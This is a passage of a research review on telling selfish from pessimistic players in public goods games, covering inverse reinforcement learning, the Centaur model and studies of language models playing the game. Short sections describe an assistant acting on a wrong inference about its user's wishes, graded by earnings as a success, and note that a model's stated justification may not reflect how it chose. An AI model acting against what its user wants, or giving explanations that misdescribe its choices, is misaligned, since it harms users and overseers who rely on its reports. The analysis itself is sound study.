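Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently Upset*, tested whether the chance to be selfish makes people think worse of others. They used a variation on the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide tokens and the other has no say. The recipient could secretly accept a side payment in exchange for making the total smaller. Dictators who were able to take more of the recipient's tokens did so, and they were also more likely to believe that the recipient had accepted a side payment, even when they could win a prize for being right. Because the experimenters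 determined who could take more, the difference suggests that the chance to be selfish lowered dictators' opinion of the recipient.

Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2020), in *On self-serving strategic beliefs*, at first found no self-serving bias in players' beliefs. In their first study, also described in the 2019 working paper of the same title, a player could take money from an opponent to stop him from causing harm later. Players therefore had an incentive to think that the opponent meant harm, while neutral observers did not. When the experimenters paid both groups for accurate guesses, the players' beliefs were no different from the observers'.

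To reconcile the two results, Ging-Jehli and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data and ran a new experiment that repeated and extended the corruption game. Across three sets of data, they found no evidence that people's beliefs about others were negatively biased, but people with more to gain from thinking badly of others held less positive beliefs. One possible explanation is that people tend to give others the benefit of the doubt, but do so less when it would cost them money.

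If the same thing happens in public goods games, it probably explains only part of the pessimism there. Participants in Zurich overestimated others' contributions in almost every round. If most of them had been looking for an excuse, they would probably have underestimated those contributions. The effect could still matter for a minority, or make people less optimistic than they would otherwise be.

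A person who needs an excuse also differs somewhat from both Nora and Miles. Unlike Nora, she might give something if she knew that everyone else had given 20 tokens, because she would no longer have an excuse. Her contribution table could therefore look like a conditional cooperator's. She differs from Miles in how she interprets vague evidence. If both hear that "many" people contribute, he might expect 10 tokens from the others while she talks herself into expecting 3. Clear information about what others have given should therefore change her behavior more than general encouragement would.

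### When both explanations are partly true

Even without an excuse, a player may contribute nothing out of both selfishness and pessimism, because most conditional cooperators have a self-serving bias and contribute less than they expect others to.

Suppose a player gives half of what she expects from the others, minus one token. If she expects 2 tokens, she gives nothing. Miles would give 2 with the same expectation, so her low expectation alone doesn't explain her zero. If she expected 20, she would give 9, which Nora would never do. Higher expectations could raise her contribution from 0 to 9, but only a change in her preferences would raise it from 9 to 20. Because her preferences and expectations both limit what she gives, it makes little sense to classify her zero as either selfish or pessimistic. It is more useful to measure how much more she would give if she expected more.

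Expectations may also be part of her reason for holding back. A contribution table shows only the others' average, so she may suspect that one of them is free-riding. An experimenter could test this by showing her each member's contribution instead.

### How many late zeros depend on expectations

We can estimate only roughly how many last-round zeros come from each cause, because no experiment above measured this directly. Fehr and Schmidt found that 73 percent of participants gave nothing in the last round of the experiments they collected. In the two Zurich studies, 23 and 30 percent entered zero in every row of the contribution table. If all such people give nothing in the last round, they account for 23 to 30 of every 73 zeros. The rest, about 59 to 68 percent of the zeros, would come from people who say they would give something if others gave enough.

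This estimate is probably too high, because many people who aren't strict free-riders would give only a token or two. If another 10 percent of participants are effectively selfish, the estimate falls to between 45 and 55 percent. The estimate also combines experiments with different participants, group sizes and returns, so the true figure for any one experiment could be well outside these ranges.

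The largest uncertainty is whether people's schedules are still the same in the last round. Andreozzi and colleagues asked for a new schedule every round in Trento, and 55 of the 87 people who began as conditional cooperators later changed type. If the same share of the 77 percent who weren't free-riders in Zurich had come to give nothing whatever others did, they would make up about 49 people in every 100. That is nearly enough to account for all 50 of the additional zeros, so almost none of the late zeros would depend on expectations.

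That is an extreme case, because some of the people who changed type in Trento only switched from exact to partial matching. The Zurich data also point the other way. Of the roughly 70 people who filled in the contribution table there after ten rounds, 18 (about a quarter) entered zero in every row. This is far below the 73 percent who typically give nothing in a last round, although the table's higher stakes may have made some people willing to cooperate again.

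Around half of late zeros in games like the one in Zurich therefore probably depend on expectations, though the share could be anywhere from a small minority to two thirds. Not all of these zeros would come from people like Miles. About 60 percent of the conditional cooperators in Katuščák and Miklánek's main experiment also gave more in response to meaningless random numbers. If the same share applies to people who give nothing in the last round, only about a fifth of all late zeros would come from people who match others but don't respond to random numbers. Some of those who do respond to random numbers surely care about others too, so a fifth is a cautious estimate of the share of late zeros that come from people genuinely willing to cooperate.

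## What a model would infer from contributions alone

An experimenter can ask Nora and Miles what they expect others to give, or have them fill in a contribution table. A machine-learning system trained on records of past rounds may have only the amounts they gave. If both always gave zero, the records don't distinguish them, and any inference about their motives depends partly on what the system's designers assumed the two expected.

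### Three learners

An *imitator* learns what a person does in each situation and predicts that she will do it again, without assuming anything about what she wants or believes. After Nora and Miles have both contributed zero for several rounds, it predicts that both will contribute zero again, and it will be right as long as nothing changes.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for inferring what a person values from what she does. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey it alongside a closely related method from economics. Both methods assume that people choose what they expect to turn out best, and both are used to find preferences that would explain the observed choices. This requires knowing what the person expected. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, an assumption called rational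 expectations. In the public goods game, a simple version of this assumption is that a player expects the others to contribute what they actually contribute on average.

A *joint learner* treats beliefs and preferences as two unknowns and looks for every combination that fits the choices.

Suppose Nora and Miles both gave nothing, and Miles expected nothing from the others. The learners' conclusions depend on what the others really gave.

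| Learner | The others gave nothing | The others gave 10 tokens each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitator | Both will give nothing again | Both will give nothing again |
| Inverse reinforcement learning with accurate beliefs | Either could be selfish or a conditional cooperator | Both are selfish |
| Joint learner | Either could be selfish or a conditional cooperator | Either could be selfish or a pessimistic conditional cooperator |

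Only the learner that assumes accurate beliefs reaches a firm conclusion about motives, and it is wrong about Miles.

The imitator avoids that mistake, but it can't predict what Miles would do in a situation unlike any in its records. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. Past sales alone are a poor guide to what Danes would buy if the tax were much lower, so economists estimated people's preferences and predicted purchases from those. An imitator does better when its records are varied. If they show what each person gave after both generous and stingy rounds, it can learn that Miles gives more after generous rounds and Nora doesn't, without representing either person's preferences.

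### A gift of 2 tokens

Suppose each player follows the rule

contribution = k × belief,

where k measures her willingness to match others. Nora's k is 0 and Miles's is 1. If someone gives 2 tokens, she may have a k of 0.2 and expect 10 tokens from the others, or she may have a k of 1 and expect 2. These two people would act very differently if both learned that the others were giving 20 each, since the first would give 4 tokens and the second would give 20.

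Observing more rounds doesn't by itself separate k from beliefs. Contributions of 2, 3 and 1 fit a k of 1 with beliefs of 2, 3 and 1 as well as they fit a k of 0.2 with beliefs of 10, 15 and 5. Economists call this a failure of identification, because even unlimited data of this kind couldn't single out one explanation. A contribution of zero is even less informative, since it fits a k of zero with any belief and a belief of zero with any k.

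Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives a similar example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Manski considers six types of proposer, each either selfish or fair-minded and holding one of three expectations about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer an even split, including two selfish types who expect low offers to be rejected too often. Their offers can make them look fair, which is the opposite of what can happen in the public goods game, where low expectations of others can make a fair person look selfish.

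The problem is not limited to these two games. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, many different reward functions produce exactly the same behavior, so a learner can't identify the right one from any amount of behavioral data, even if it knows how actions lead to outcomes. Uncertainty about what the person believes adds more ambiguity.

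### When the learner assumes accurate beliefs

A learner that assumes accurate beliefs divides a player's contribution by what the others actually gave. Its estimate is therefore

estimated k = true k × belief / others' actual average.

The estimate is too low if the player is too pessimistic and too high if she is too optimistic.

| True k | Belief | Others' actual average | Contribution | Estimated k |
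| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

In the laboratory, the learner would usually overestimate people's willingness to match, because participants tend to expect too much from others. When Neugebauer and his colleagues gave participants feedback, people contributed 24.4 percent of their endowment on average and expected 32.6 percent from their partners, which makes k about 0.75. But every participant was also somebody's partner, so the partners' actual average was 24.4 percent too. A learner that compared people's average contribution with their partners' would estimate a k of 1, which means exact matching. That estimate would not explain why contributions decline, since exact matchers with accurate beliefs have no reason to start giving less.

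The Zurich students in Frey and Meier's field experiment instead underestimated others, guessing that 57 percent of students gave when 67 percent did. If the same rule applied to donations, the learner would understate the students' willingness to match others' giving by about 15 percent.

This assumption can mislead even when people's expectations are right on average. Suppose Miles correctly expects groups in his session to give 8 tokens on average. One group gives 5 and another gives 11, but he decides before seeing either amount, so he gives 8 both times. A learner that uses the actual amounts as his beliefs would find that his contributions don't respond to the others at all. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026) analyses this problem for choices within networks and shows that using observed averages in place of expectations can bias estimates of how strongly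 people influence one another. Its proposed correction still assumes that expectations are consistent with how people behave in equilibrium, and the paper warns that this assumption may lack a principled basis in some settings.

Manski doubts that people have rational expectations in most settings. To form accurate expectations, ordinary people would have to solve the same statistical problems as economists, who often can't solve them even though they have much more data. He also shows how a wrong assumption about beliefs can lead to a wrong conclusion about preferences. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what schooling would earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

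### How strongly a zero suggests selfishness

A learner that can't be certain of someone's motives can still estimate how likely each explanation is. Fischbacher and Gächter classified 23 percent of their participants as free-riders and 55 percent as conditional cooperators. For illustration, we can leave out the remaining 22 percent and assume that free-riders give nothing 95 percent of the time in any round. We can also assume that conditional cooperators give nothing 10 percent of the time early in the game and 60 percent of the time late in it. These three rates were not measured. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a zero contribution comes from a free-rider is the number of zeros from free-riders divided by the number from both groups.

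| Per 78 people | Early round | Late round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros from the 23 free-riders | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Zeros from the 55 conditional cooperators | 5.5 | 33.0 |
| Probability that a zero comes from a free-rider | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Contributing nothing is strong evidence of selfishness early on but fairly weak evidence later. The learner would start with a probability of 23/78, or 0.29, that someone is a free-rider, and a late contribution of zero would raise it by only about 10 percentage points.

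The probabilities depend somewhat on the starting shares. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found 19.2 percent free-riders and 61.3 percent conditional cooperators. With those shares, the probabilities fall to 0.75 and 0.33.

The assumed rates matter more, especially in early rounds. The late rates imply that about 70 percent of these people give nothing, close to the 73 percent that Fehr and Schmidt found in final rounds. But the early rates imply that 35 percent give nothing, while only 15 percent of Andreoni's Strangers gave nothing in the first round. Although his game and participants were different, the gap suggests that many free-riders give something at first, as some did in Zurich. If 15 percent of people give nothing in early rounds, including 10 percent of conditional cooperators,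 the probability that an early zero comes from a free-rider is only 0.53.

A learner could also go wrong by treating each zero as independent evidence. Suppose someone gives nothing in five consecutive late rounds. If a conditional cooperator had an independent 60 percent chance of giving nothing in each round, five zeros would raise the probability that she is selfish to 0.81. But her zeros probably come from the same low expectation, which another round with an uncooperative group won't change. If 60 percent of conditional cooperators have stopped giving for the rest of the game, the probability after five zeros is 0.35. This is slightly lower than after one zero, because free-riders occasionally give something and cooperators who have stopped giving don't.

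### Learning beliefs and preferences together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that accounts for false beliefs and temptation as well as preferences. In one example, a man takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe, passing the Noodle Shop, which is closed. He may have gone that way to avoid a tempting donut shop, or he may have wanted noodles and not known that the Noodle Shop was closed. The learner allows for both explanations, so it treats his route as a sign that he likes noodles a lot if he believed the Noodle Shop was open, but as no evidence either way if he knew it was closed.

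Evans and colleagues showed the same route to 40 people and asked them to explain it. The learner and the people both ranked false beliefs, simple preferences and temptation as the three most plausible kinds of explanation, with temptation third. So people don't automatically assume that what someone ends up with is what he wanted most. In the public goods game, a similar learner would infer that Miles either is unwilling to match others' contributions or expects them to contribute little, and that the more he expected from them, the less willing he must be.

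To narrow this down, the learner needs an assumption about how beliefs change. Suppose people revise their expectations by the equation Fischbacher and Gächter estimated, which moves expectations a little less than halfway toward what the others just gave. Suppose also that two people each give 2 tokens in round one and then learn that the others gave 10 on average.

| | k | Belief in round one | Belief in round two | Contribution in round two |
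| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist who matches little | 0.2 | 10 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Pessimist who matches fully | 1 | 2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Miles and Nora made identical first contributions, but their second contributions differ. The second contributions would also differ if both had first given zero, because Miles would come to expect about 4.3 tokens and give that much, while Nora would give nothing again. If the others had given nothing, however, Miles would expect only about 0.1 tokens and give zero again. Records from groups that have stopped contributing are therefore the least useful for telling the two apart, however many rounds they cover.

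This method relies on an assumption about how people learn instead of one about what they believe. If a willing matcher kept expecting 2 tokens after seeing others give more, the learner would wrongly estimate her k as 0.2. The estimate would also be wrong if seeing others give changed her willingness to match them as well as her expectations. Hausladen and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning to model real players as switching between cooperative and uncooperative intentions, and a change in expectations could look much like such a switch.

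Economists have looked for ways to avoid assuming that players' beliefs are accurate. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, show that a researcher can test whether beliefs are accurate by using an exclusion restriction. In such games, this typically means that some variable affects one player's payoff directly but affects the other player's choice only through what she expects the first to do. An earlier working paper version explains that recovering players' preferences also requires good estimates of their beliefs at several values of that variable, so even this method needs some outside information about beliefs.

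*Identification of Non-Equilibrium Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (Aguirregabiria and Xie, 2021) applies a similar idea to experiments, where the researcher can change the other players' payoffs without changing the participant's own. In a public goods game, an experimenter could keep Miles's return at 0.4 and raise everyone else's to 1.2, so that they would profit from contributing. Miles should then expect the others to give more and so give more himself, while Nora, in the same position, should still give nothing.

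But this method gives a clear answer only if the others' payoffs affect a player's choice solely through her expectations. Someone who dislikes inequality, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, cares directly about what the others earn. If she changed her contribution, the learner couldn't tell whether she expected more from them or minded the new difference in earnings. The method is therefore most reliable for people who care only about their own money, and the learner is still trying to find out whether Nora and Miles are such people.

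### Why simpler explanations don't solve the problem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits people's behavior isn't enough to infer their preferences when the learner doesn't know how rational they are. They split an explanation of behavior into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes any biases and mistakes. They prove that any behavior fits any reward function if the planner is strange enough.

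Someone who keeps her tokens may want to keep them and choose accordingly. She may instead want to give them away but always choose the worst option by her own standards, or she may want nothing and keep them out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such odd explanations can be at least as simple as the sensible one, because describing real human biases takes a lot of detail.

In a more realistic example, Vera matches others' contributions because she misunderstands the payoffs, while Miles matches them because he wants to. Their contribution tables are identical, so a model could fit both perfectly without identifying what either of them wants.

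Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about human reasoning that it can't get from behavior alone. Some possible assumptions are implausible, such as that people always choose what they like least. Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim that preferences are unknowable, and they note that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. For Vera, a designer might assume that someone who correctly explains the payoffs also takes them into account when she chooses. That seems sensible, but her contributions can't confirm it.

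### Which data would help

If a learner knows either what a person wants or what she expects, it can often work out the other. Rawat and Rust describe a study that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about how their serves affected their chances. The researchers could do this because they could assume that the players wanted to win. In the public goods game, if Miles's contribution table shows that he exactly matches what others give, a contribution of 4 tokens means that he expects them to give 4.

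If the person who gave 2 tokens says she expected others to give 10, her k is 0.2. Manski recommends routinely collecting data on expectations, and there is evidence that it improves predictions. *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008) combined choices in the ultimatum game with players' stated expectations. According to the published abstract, the resulting model predicted choices, including ones it hadn't been fitted to, much better than a model that assumed rational expectations.

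But people don't always state their beliefs honestly. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) cites evidence that people paid for both a choice and a guess sometimes hedge, like the cautious player described earlier. And a stated belief of zero still wouldn't distinguish Nora from Miles.

The most useful extra fact about those two is what each would give if the others gave a lot. One binding answer to "how much would you give if the others gave 20 each?" would separate them, so the learner doesn't need all 21 rows of a contribution table. A second answer, for a middling amount, would help identify people who match others only up to a point. To separate Miles from Vera, the learner would also need data on whether they understand the payoffs.

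### An assistant that chooses for them

A wrong inference matters more if a system acts on it. Suppose Nora and Miles each have an assistant that knows what the other three members will give and decides how much to contribute in a new one-shot game. With the usual payoffs, the assistants' mistakes would have the following results.

| Person and mistaken inference | Others give | Assistant gives | Person would give | Person earns | Would have earned |
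| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miles, taken for selfish | 20 each | 0 | 20 | 44 | 32 |
| Miles, taken for unconditionally generous | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Nora, taken for a conditional cooperator | 20 each | 20 | 0 | 32 | 44 |

The first mistake is easy to miss because Miles earns 12 tokens more than he would have by his own choice. A company that judged the assistant by its users' earnings would count this as a success, even though Miles didn't want it and each of the other members loses 8 tokens. If all four members are like Miles and each has an assistant that takes him for selfish, everyone earns 20 tokens instead of 32. Their zero contributions would then go into the records and seem to confirm that they are selfish.

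Both an imitator and a learner that assumes people's beliefs are accurate could make this mistake after seeing Miles give nothing to a group that was more generous than he expected. A joint learner's estimate would reflect the uncertainty, but it would still have to choose between giving and keeping. Suppose Miles matches others' contributions because he dislikes being ahead, and his α and β are both 0.8, as in the earlier example of inequality aversion. When the others give 20 each, giving is worth 32 to him and keeping is worth 28, so he loses the equivalent of 4 if the assistant wrongly keeps his tokens. Nora, who is selfish, loses 12 if it wrongly gives hers. An assistant that wants to minimise its user's expected loss should give only if the probability that the user is selfish is below 0.25.

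After a late zero, that probability is 0.40 in the Bayesian example, so the assistant should keep the tokens even though the person is more likely to be a conditional cooperator. The expected loss from keeping them is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 tokens. If the time and trouble of being asked matter less to her than 2.4 tokens, and she would answer truthfully, the assistant should ask her what she would like to do.

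A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat conditional willingness to give as unconditional. If the records come only from early rounds with generous groups, Miles gives a lot in all of them, and a model that imitates him may learn that he gives regardless of what others do. In a group of free-riders, it would contribute all 20 of his tokens and leave him with 8, while each of the others earned 28. Nora's records can mislead it in the same way if she gave early in a fixed group to keep the others contributing. If it copied those contributions in the last round, she would end up 12 tokens worse off.

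User feedback can correct these mistakes only if the system knows what the users believe. If Miles sees that his assistant gave 20 tokens and wrongly thinks the others gave nothing, he may give it a bad rating for a choice he would have approved of if he had known what they gave. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a formal method for interpreting a person's feedback using a model of what she thinks the AI did.

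### Forecasts that lower contributions

If people hear a model's correct prediction of low contributions, they may contribute even less. On the average Zurich schedule (0.956 + 0.425 × belief), people who expect 8 tokens from the others give 4.4. If they read and believe a forecast of 2 tokens, they give 1.8, so the forecast looks accurate even though it caused the drop.

How a forecast affects contributions depends on who is in the population. The table assumes that everyone believes the forecast.

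| Forecast | Everyone follows the average schedule | Everyone is like Miles | 23% are like Nora, 77% like Miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 10 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 20 | 15.4 |

If everyone is like Miles, every forecast comes true, so an accurate forecast is no evidence that the forecaster understood anything about them. If everyone follows the average schedule, only a forecast of about 1.7 tokens comes true. If a forecaster publishes a prediction of 4.4 that would have been correct if kept private, then updates it to match each new group's contributions, contributions fall to 2.8, then 2.1, and eventually about 1.7. They fell the same way in the earlier example of identical players with naive beliefs, but there feedback lowered expectations, whereas here each group plays only once and the published forecasts lower them.

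Real people would probably respond less than this, because they may not believe a forecast or may read it too quickly to remember it. If a forecast of 2 tokens moved expectations only halfway, from 8 to 5, the average contribution would fall to 3.1. The students who heard Frey and Meier's low figure didn't give significantly less than those who heard nothing, though that figure was only mildly discouraging and described past rather than future donations.

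A forecaster could avoid some of this by publishing how contributions depend on expectations, instead of a single number. Based on the average Zurich schedule, the forecast would be that people give about 5 tokens when they expect 10, and about 9 when they expect 20. This would remain true whatever readers came to expect, as long as the schedule didn't change.

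## How trained models predict and play public goods games

Researchers have fitted an inverse reinforcement learning model and an imitation model to records of human choices. Others have had language models play the game, and one study had the models fill in a full contribution table.

### An inverse reinforcement learner for public goods data

Hausladen and colleagues used 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in games of 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Their model treats the others' average contribution as the situation a player faces and her own contribution as her action. It doesn't include what she expected the others to give. It assumes that in each round she has one of several hidden "intentions", each with its own reward function, and estimates how often she switches between them.

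Adding a second intention improved predictions on held-out data more than adding any further one did. But it also raised the Bayesian information criterion by 75. This criterion penalises extra parameters, and lower values are normally better, so the increase weakens the case for a second intention.

Hausladen and colleagues also sorted people by how their contributions changed over time, which gave six groups in the ten-round games. One group gave almost nothing throughout, even when their group-mates were generous early on. These people are probably more like Nora than Miles, who would have given more after seeing others be generous. People in another group contributed almost everything at first and then abruptly stopped, at different points in the game. Hausladen and colleagues compare them to players who cooperate until someone defects and then never cooperate again. Miles would look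 the same if his group's contributions collapsed, but he would start giving again if they recovered.

The most unusual group, the "Switchers", made up 21.4 percent of all participants. They moved between high and low contributions, with close to a 50 percent chance of changing intention each round. Their contributions correlated only weakly with those of their group-mates (0.14, compared with 0.41 for everyone else), so conditional cooperation explains little of their behavior. They may have been experimenting, as Hausladen and colleagues suggest, but a model with two intentions and a near-even chance of switching is hard to distinguish from one in which people choose almost at random. Switchers were 41 percent of participants in 7-round games, 34 percent in 10-round games, 10 percent in 20-round games and absent from 30-round games. If switching were a lasting trait, its frequency shouldn't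 depend so much on the length of the game.

Sorting people into the six groups explains only 29.5 percent of the variation in their contribution patterns. About a quarter of participants were closer to another group than to their own.

To check that their participants were typical, Hausladen and colleagues also classified them by their first contribution alone. They counted anyone who gave at most 10 percent of the endowment as a free-rider (14.0 percent) and anyone who gave between 10 and 90 percent as a conditional cooperator (58.4 percent). These shares are fairly close to those in studies that used contribution tables, but that doesn't show that the labels are right for individuals. Miles would count as a free-rider if he began by expecting little from others, and someone who always gives half her tokens would count as a conditional cooperator.

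### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a much more general imitator. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict human choices in 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

Each training example is a transcript of one person's session, containing the instructions, what she saw, what she chose and any feedback. During training, the model was scored only on its predictions of her choices. A transcript would include her expectations of other people only if the experimenters had asked for them.

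Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 64 percent for a typical human response. The original Llama scored 0.58 (about 56 percent), and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks scored 0.56 (about 57 percent). In the preprint's full results, Centaur did better than the specialised model in 30 of the 32 tasks that had one.

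None of the 40 tasks in those results is a public goods game, so the results don't show how well Centaur predicts contributions. Binz and colleagues planned to add economic games to a later dataset. They tested Centaur on some economic games it hadn't been trained on and report that it captured people's choices well.

They also tested how well it generalises. It still predicted people's choices better than Llama did when a story about spaceships became one about magic carpets, when a task with two options gained a third, and when the task was logical reasoning, which was not in the training data. But these changes don't affect what participants expect of other people. For public goods games, a more useful test would be to train a model on groups with declining contributions and see whether it could predict what the same people would give after learning that their new partners were generous.

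Another of their tests involved expectations more directly, using an earlier experiment in which people tried to predict choices in four economic games. The choices were made either by humans or by an artificial agent whose choices had similar overall statistics. When Centaur simulated a participant, it predicted the human choices correctly 64 percent of the time and the artificial ones 35 percent of the time. The original participants showed a similar pattern. This suggests that Centaur can imitate how people form expectations of each other, but it doesn't show whether Centaur can predict how much people would contribute given those expectations.

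### How much Centaur relies on past choices

Some critics suspect that Centaur predicts people's next choices mainly from their previous ones. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) divides the information in a transcript into instructions, stimuli, feedback and past choices. The strongest version of the criticism, which the paper calls "history sufficiency", is that instructions, stimuli and feedback add nothing once the model has the past choices. A weaker version is that the model uses the transcript's layout to find the choices but does not use the meaning of the other statements. According to the paper, earlier studies had partly tested the strongest version and had not tested the weaker one.

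One of Binz and colleagues' checks suggests that Centaur's predictions depend a good deal on seeing past choices. In two experiments where each decision could stand alone, they had Centaur predict each response without the earlier ones. It then did only about as well as the specialised models.

In a public goods game, a model could rely on past choices and still look very accurate. Like the imitator described earlier, it would correctly predict that Nora and Miles will both keep contributing zero in groups that give little. It would be wrong about Miles only if the others became generous. That rarely happens in ordinary records, because contributions usually decline and stay low, so the error would barely affect the model's average score.

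Other critics object to treating good predictions as an explanation of how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether similar outputs show that Centaur and people share any cognitive mechanism. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) also argues that prediction isn't explanation, though it credits the project with bringing data from many experiments into a common format. Binz and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by using Centaur to find choices in a consumer task that a simpler model had failed to predict, then improving that model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. Researchers could do the same with public goods data if Centaur predicted well when people's expectations changed.

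### Reasoning models that keep their tokens

Language models can also play the game themselves. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, told each model that it was in a group of four, that everyone had 100 points, and that it could contribute all of its points or none. The experimenters doubled the contributions and split them equally, so the marginal per capita return was 0.5. They ran 100 one-shot trials per model and compared reasoning models, which are designed to reason at length before answering, with similar non-reasoning models.

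| Developer | Models compared | Contributed, without extended reasoning | Contributed, with extended reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99% | 93% |

All four model families contributed less with reasoning on, but reasoning alone doesn't determine what a model does. Claude contributed in nearly every trial with reasoning on, while DeepSeek V3 usually kept its points even without reasoning. The experiment only used models available by early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

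Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through a series of steps before choosing. Its contribution rate fell from 96 percent to 33 percent with 15 steps. In one trial, however, the last of the five steps GPT-4o generated was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the instructions hadn't told it to maximise its own earnings. The procedure may therefore have given the model a selfish goal as well as more time to reason.

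We can't tell from these one-shot results whether a model's contributions depend on what others give, because the prompt described everything about the other players as uncertain. When o1 kept its points, its choice could reflect either selfish preferences or low expectations of others, as Nora's and Miles's choices could.

Li and Shirado's repeated games are more informative. They formed groups of four with different numbers of GPT-4o and o1 players, and after each of ten rounds told each player what the others had chosen and what it had earned. The contribution rate stayed very high in all-GPT-4o groups and at about 20 percent in all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on, especially when there were more o1 players, while o1 contributed more. Because the experimenters chose who was in each group, this is good evidence that both models respond to the other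 players.

It's less clear which information the models respond to. If GPT-4o is the only contributor, the feedback shows both that nobody else gave and that it earned 50 points instead of the 100 it could have kept. Either could lead it to stop contributing. Burton-Chellew and Guérin tried to resolve the same ambiguity in people by hiding one kind of information.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) studied a longer game in which seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. Each round, every copy chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't, then contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them among the group's members. When all seven copies joined the same group, each got back only about 0.23 tokens for every token it contributed.

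| Model | Average contribution | Gave 15 tokens or more | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 66% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 11% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 0% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% |

The reasoning models (the last five rows) gave less on average than Llama and GPT-4o, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. But o3-mini's average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning. That comparison is tentative because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each of o3-mini's high setting and o1-preview, compared with five of the other models.

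This experiment doesn't reveal the models' contribution schedules, because all seven players were copies of the same model. Their contributions could rise and fall together even if none of them responded to the others.

The models also wrote a justification for each decision. In one example, o1-mini wrote that the others had given around 10 tokens and that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". If that describes how it chose, it was acting like Nora, since Miles would have given 10. Llama justified giving all 20 tokens partly as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", which sounds like Vera's mistake. But Llama also wrote that its contribution might lead others to reward it. A player who gives 20 tokens in a group of seven comes out ahead if the others give her at least 16 tokens in rewards, so Llama's generosity may have been strategic,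 mistaken or both. The justifications can't settle how either model chose, because a model's explanation of a choice may not describe what led to it.

### Giving language models a contribution table

In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) directly measured the contribution schedules of one family of open models, Qwen 2.5. He told each model that the others would give an average of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20 tokens, and asked for its own contribution 20 times at each amount. He repeated this at five sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are. In a separate experiment, copies of each model played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with the same payoffs as in Zurich.

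| Player | Slope of the contribution schedule | Change in contributions per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.12 to 0.23 | +0.13 tokens |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.25 to 0.34 | +0.13 tokens |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.47 to 0.70 | +0.15 tokens |
| 96 people in St. Gallen | – | −0.91 tokens |

The largest model gave about half a token more for each token the others gave, much like people in the studies described earlier. Its slope was significantly steeper than the smallest model's at every temperature. The middle model's slopes had standard errors of 0.16 to 0.18, and none was clearly different from zero.

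In the repeated game, the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, whereas the St. Gallen participants gave less and less. Teo concludes that the models don't revise their beliefs about the others during a game. The lack of decline doesn't establish this, because identical players can fully revise their beliefs and still keep contributing. The table below shows two groups whose members all give 8 tokens in round one and then respond to what the others gave in the previous round.

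| Round | Each gives 1 + 0.5 × others' last contribution | Each gives 5 + 0.5 × others' last contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
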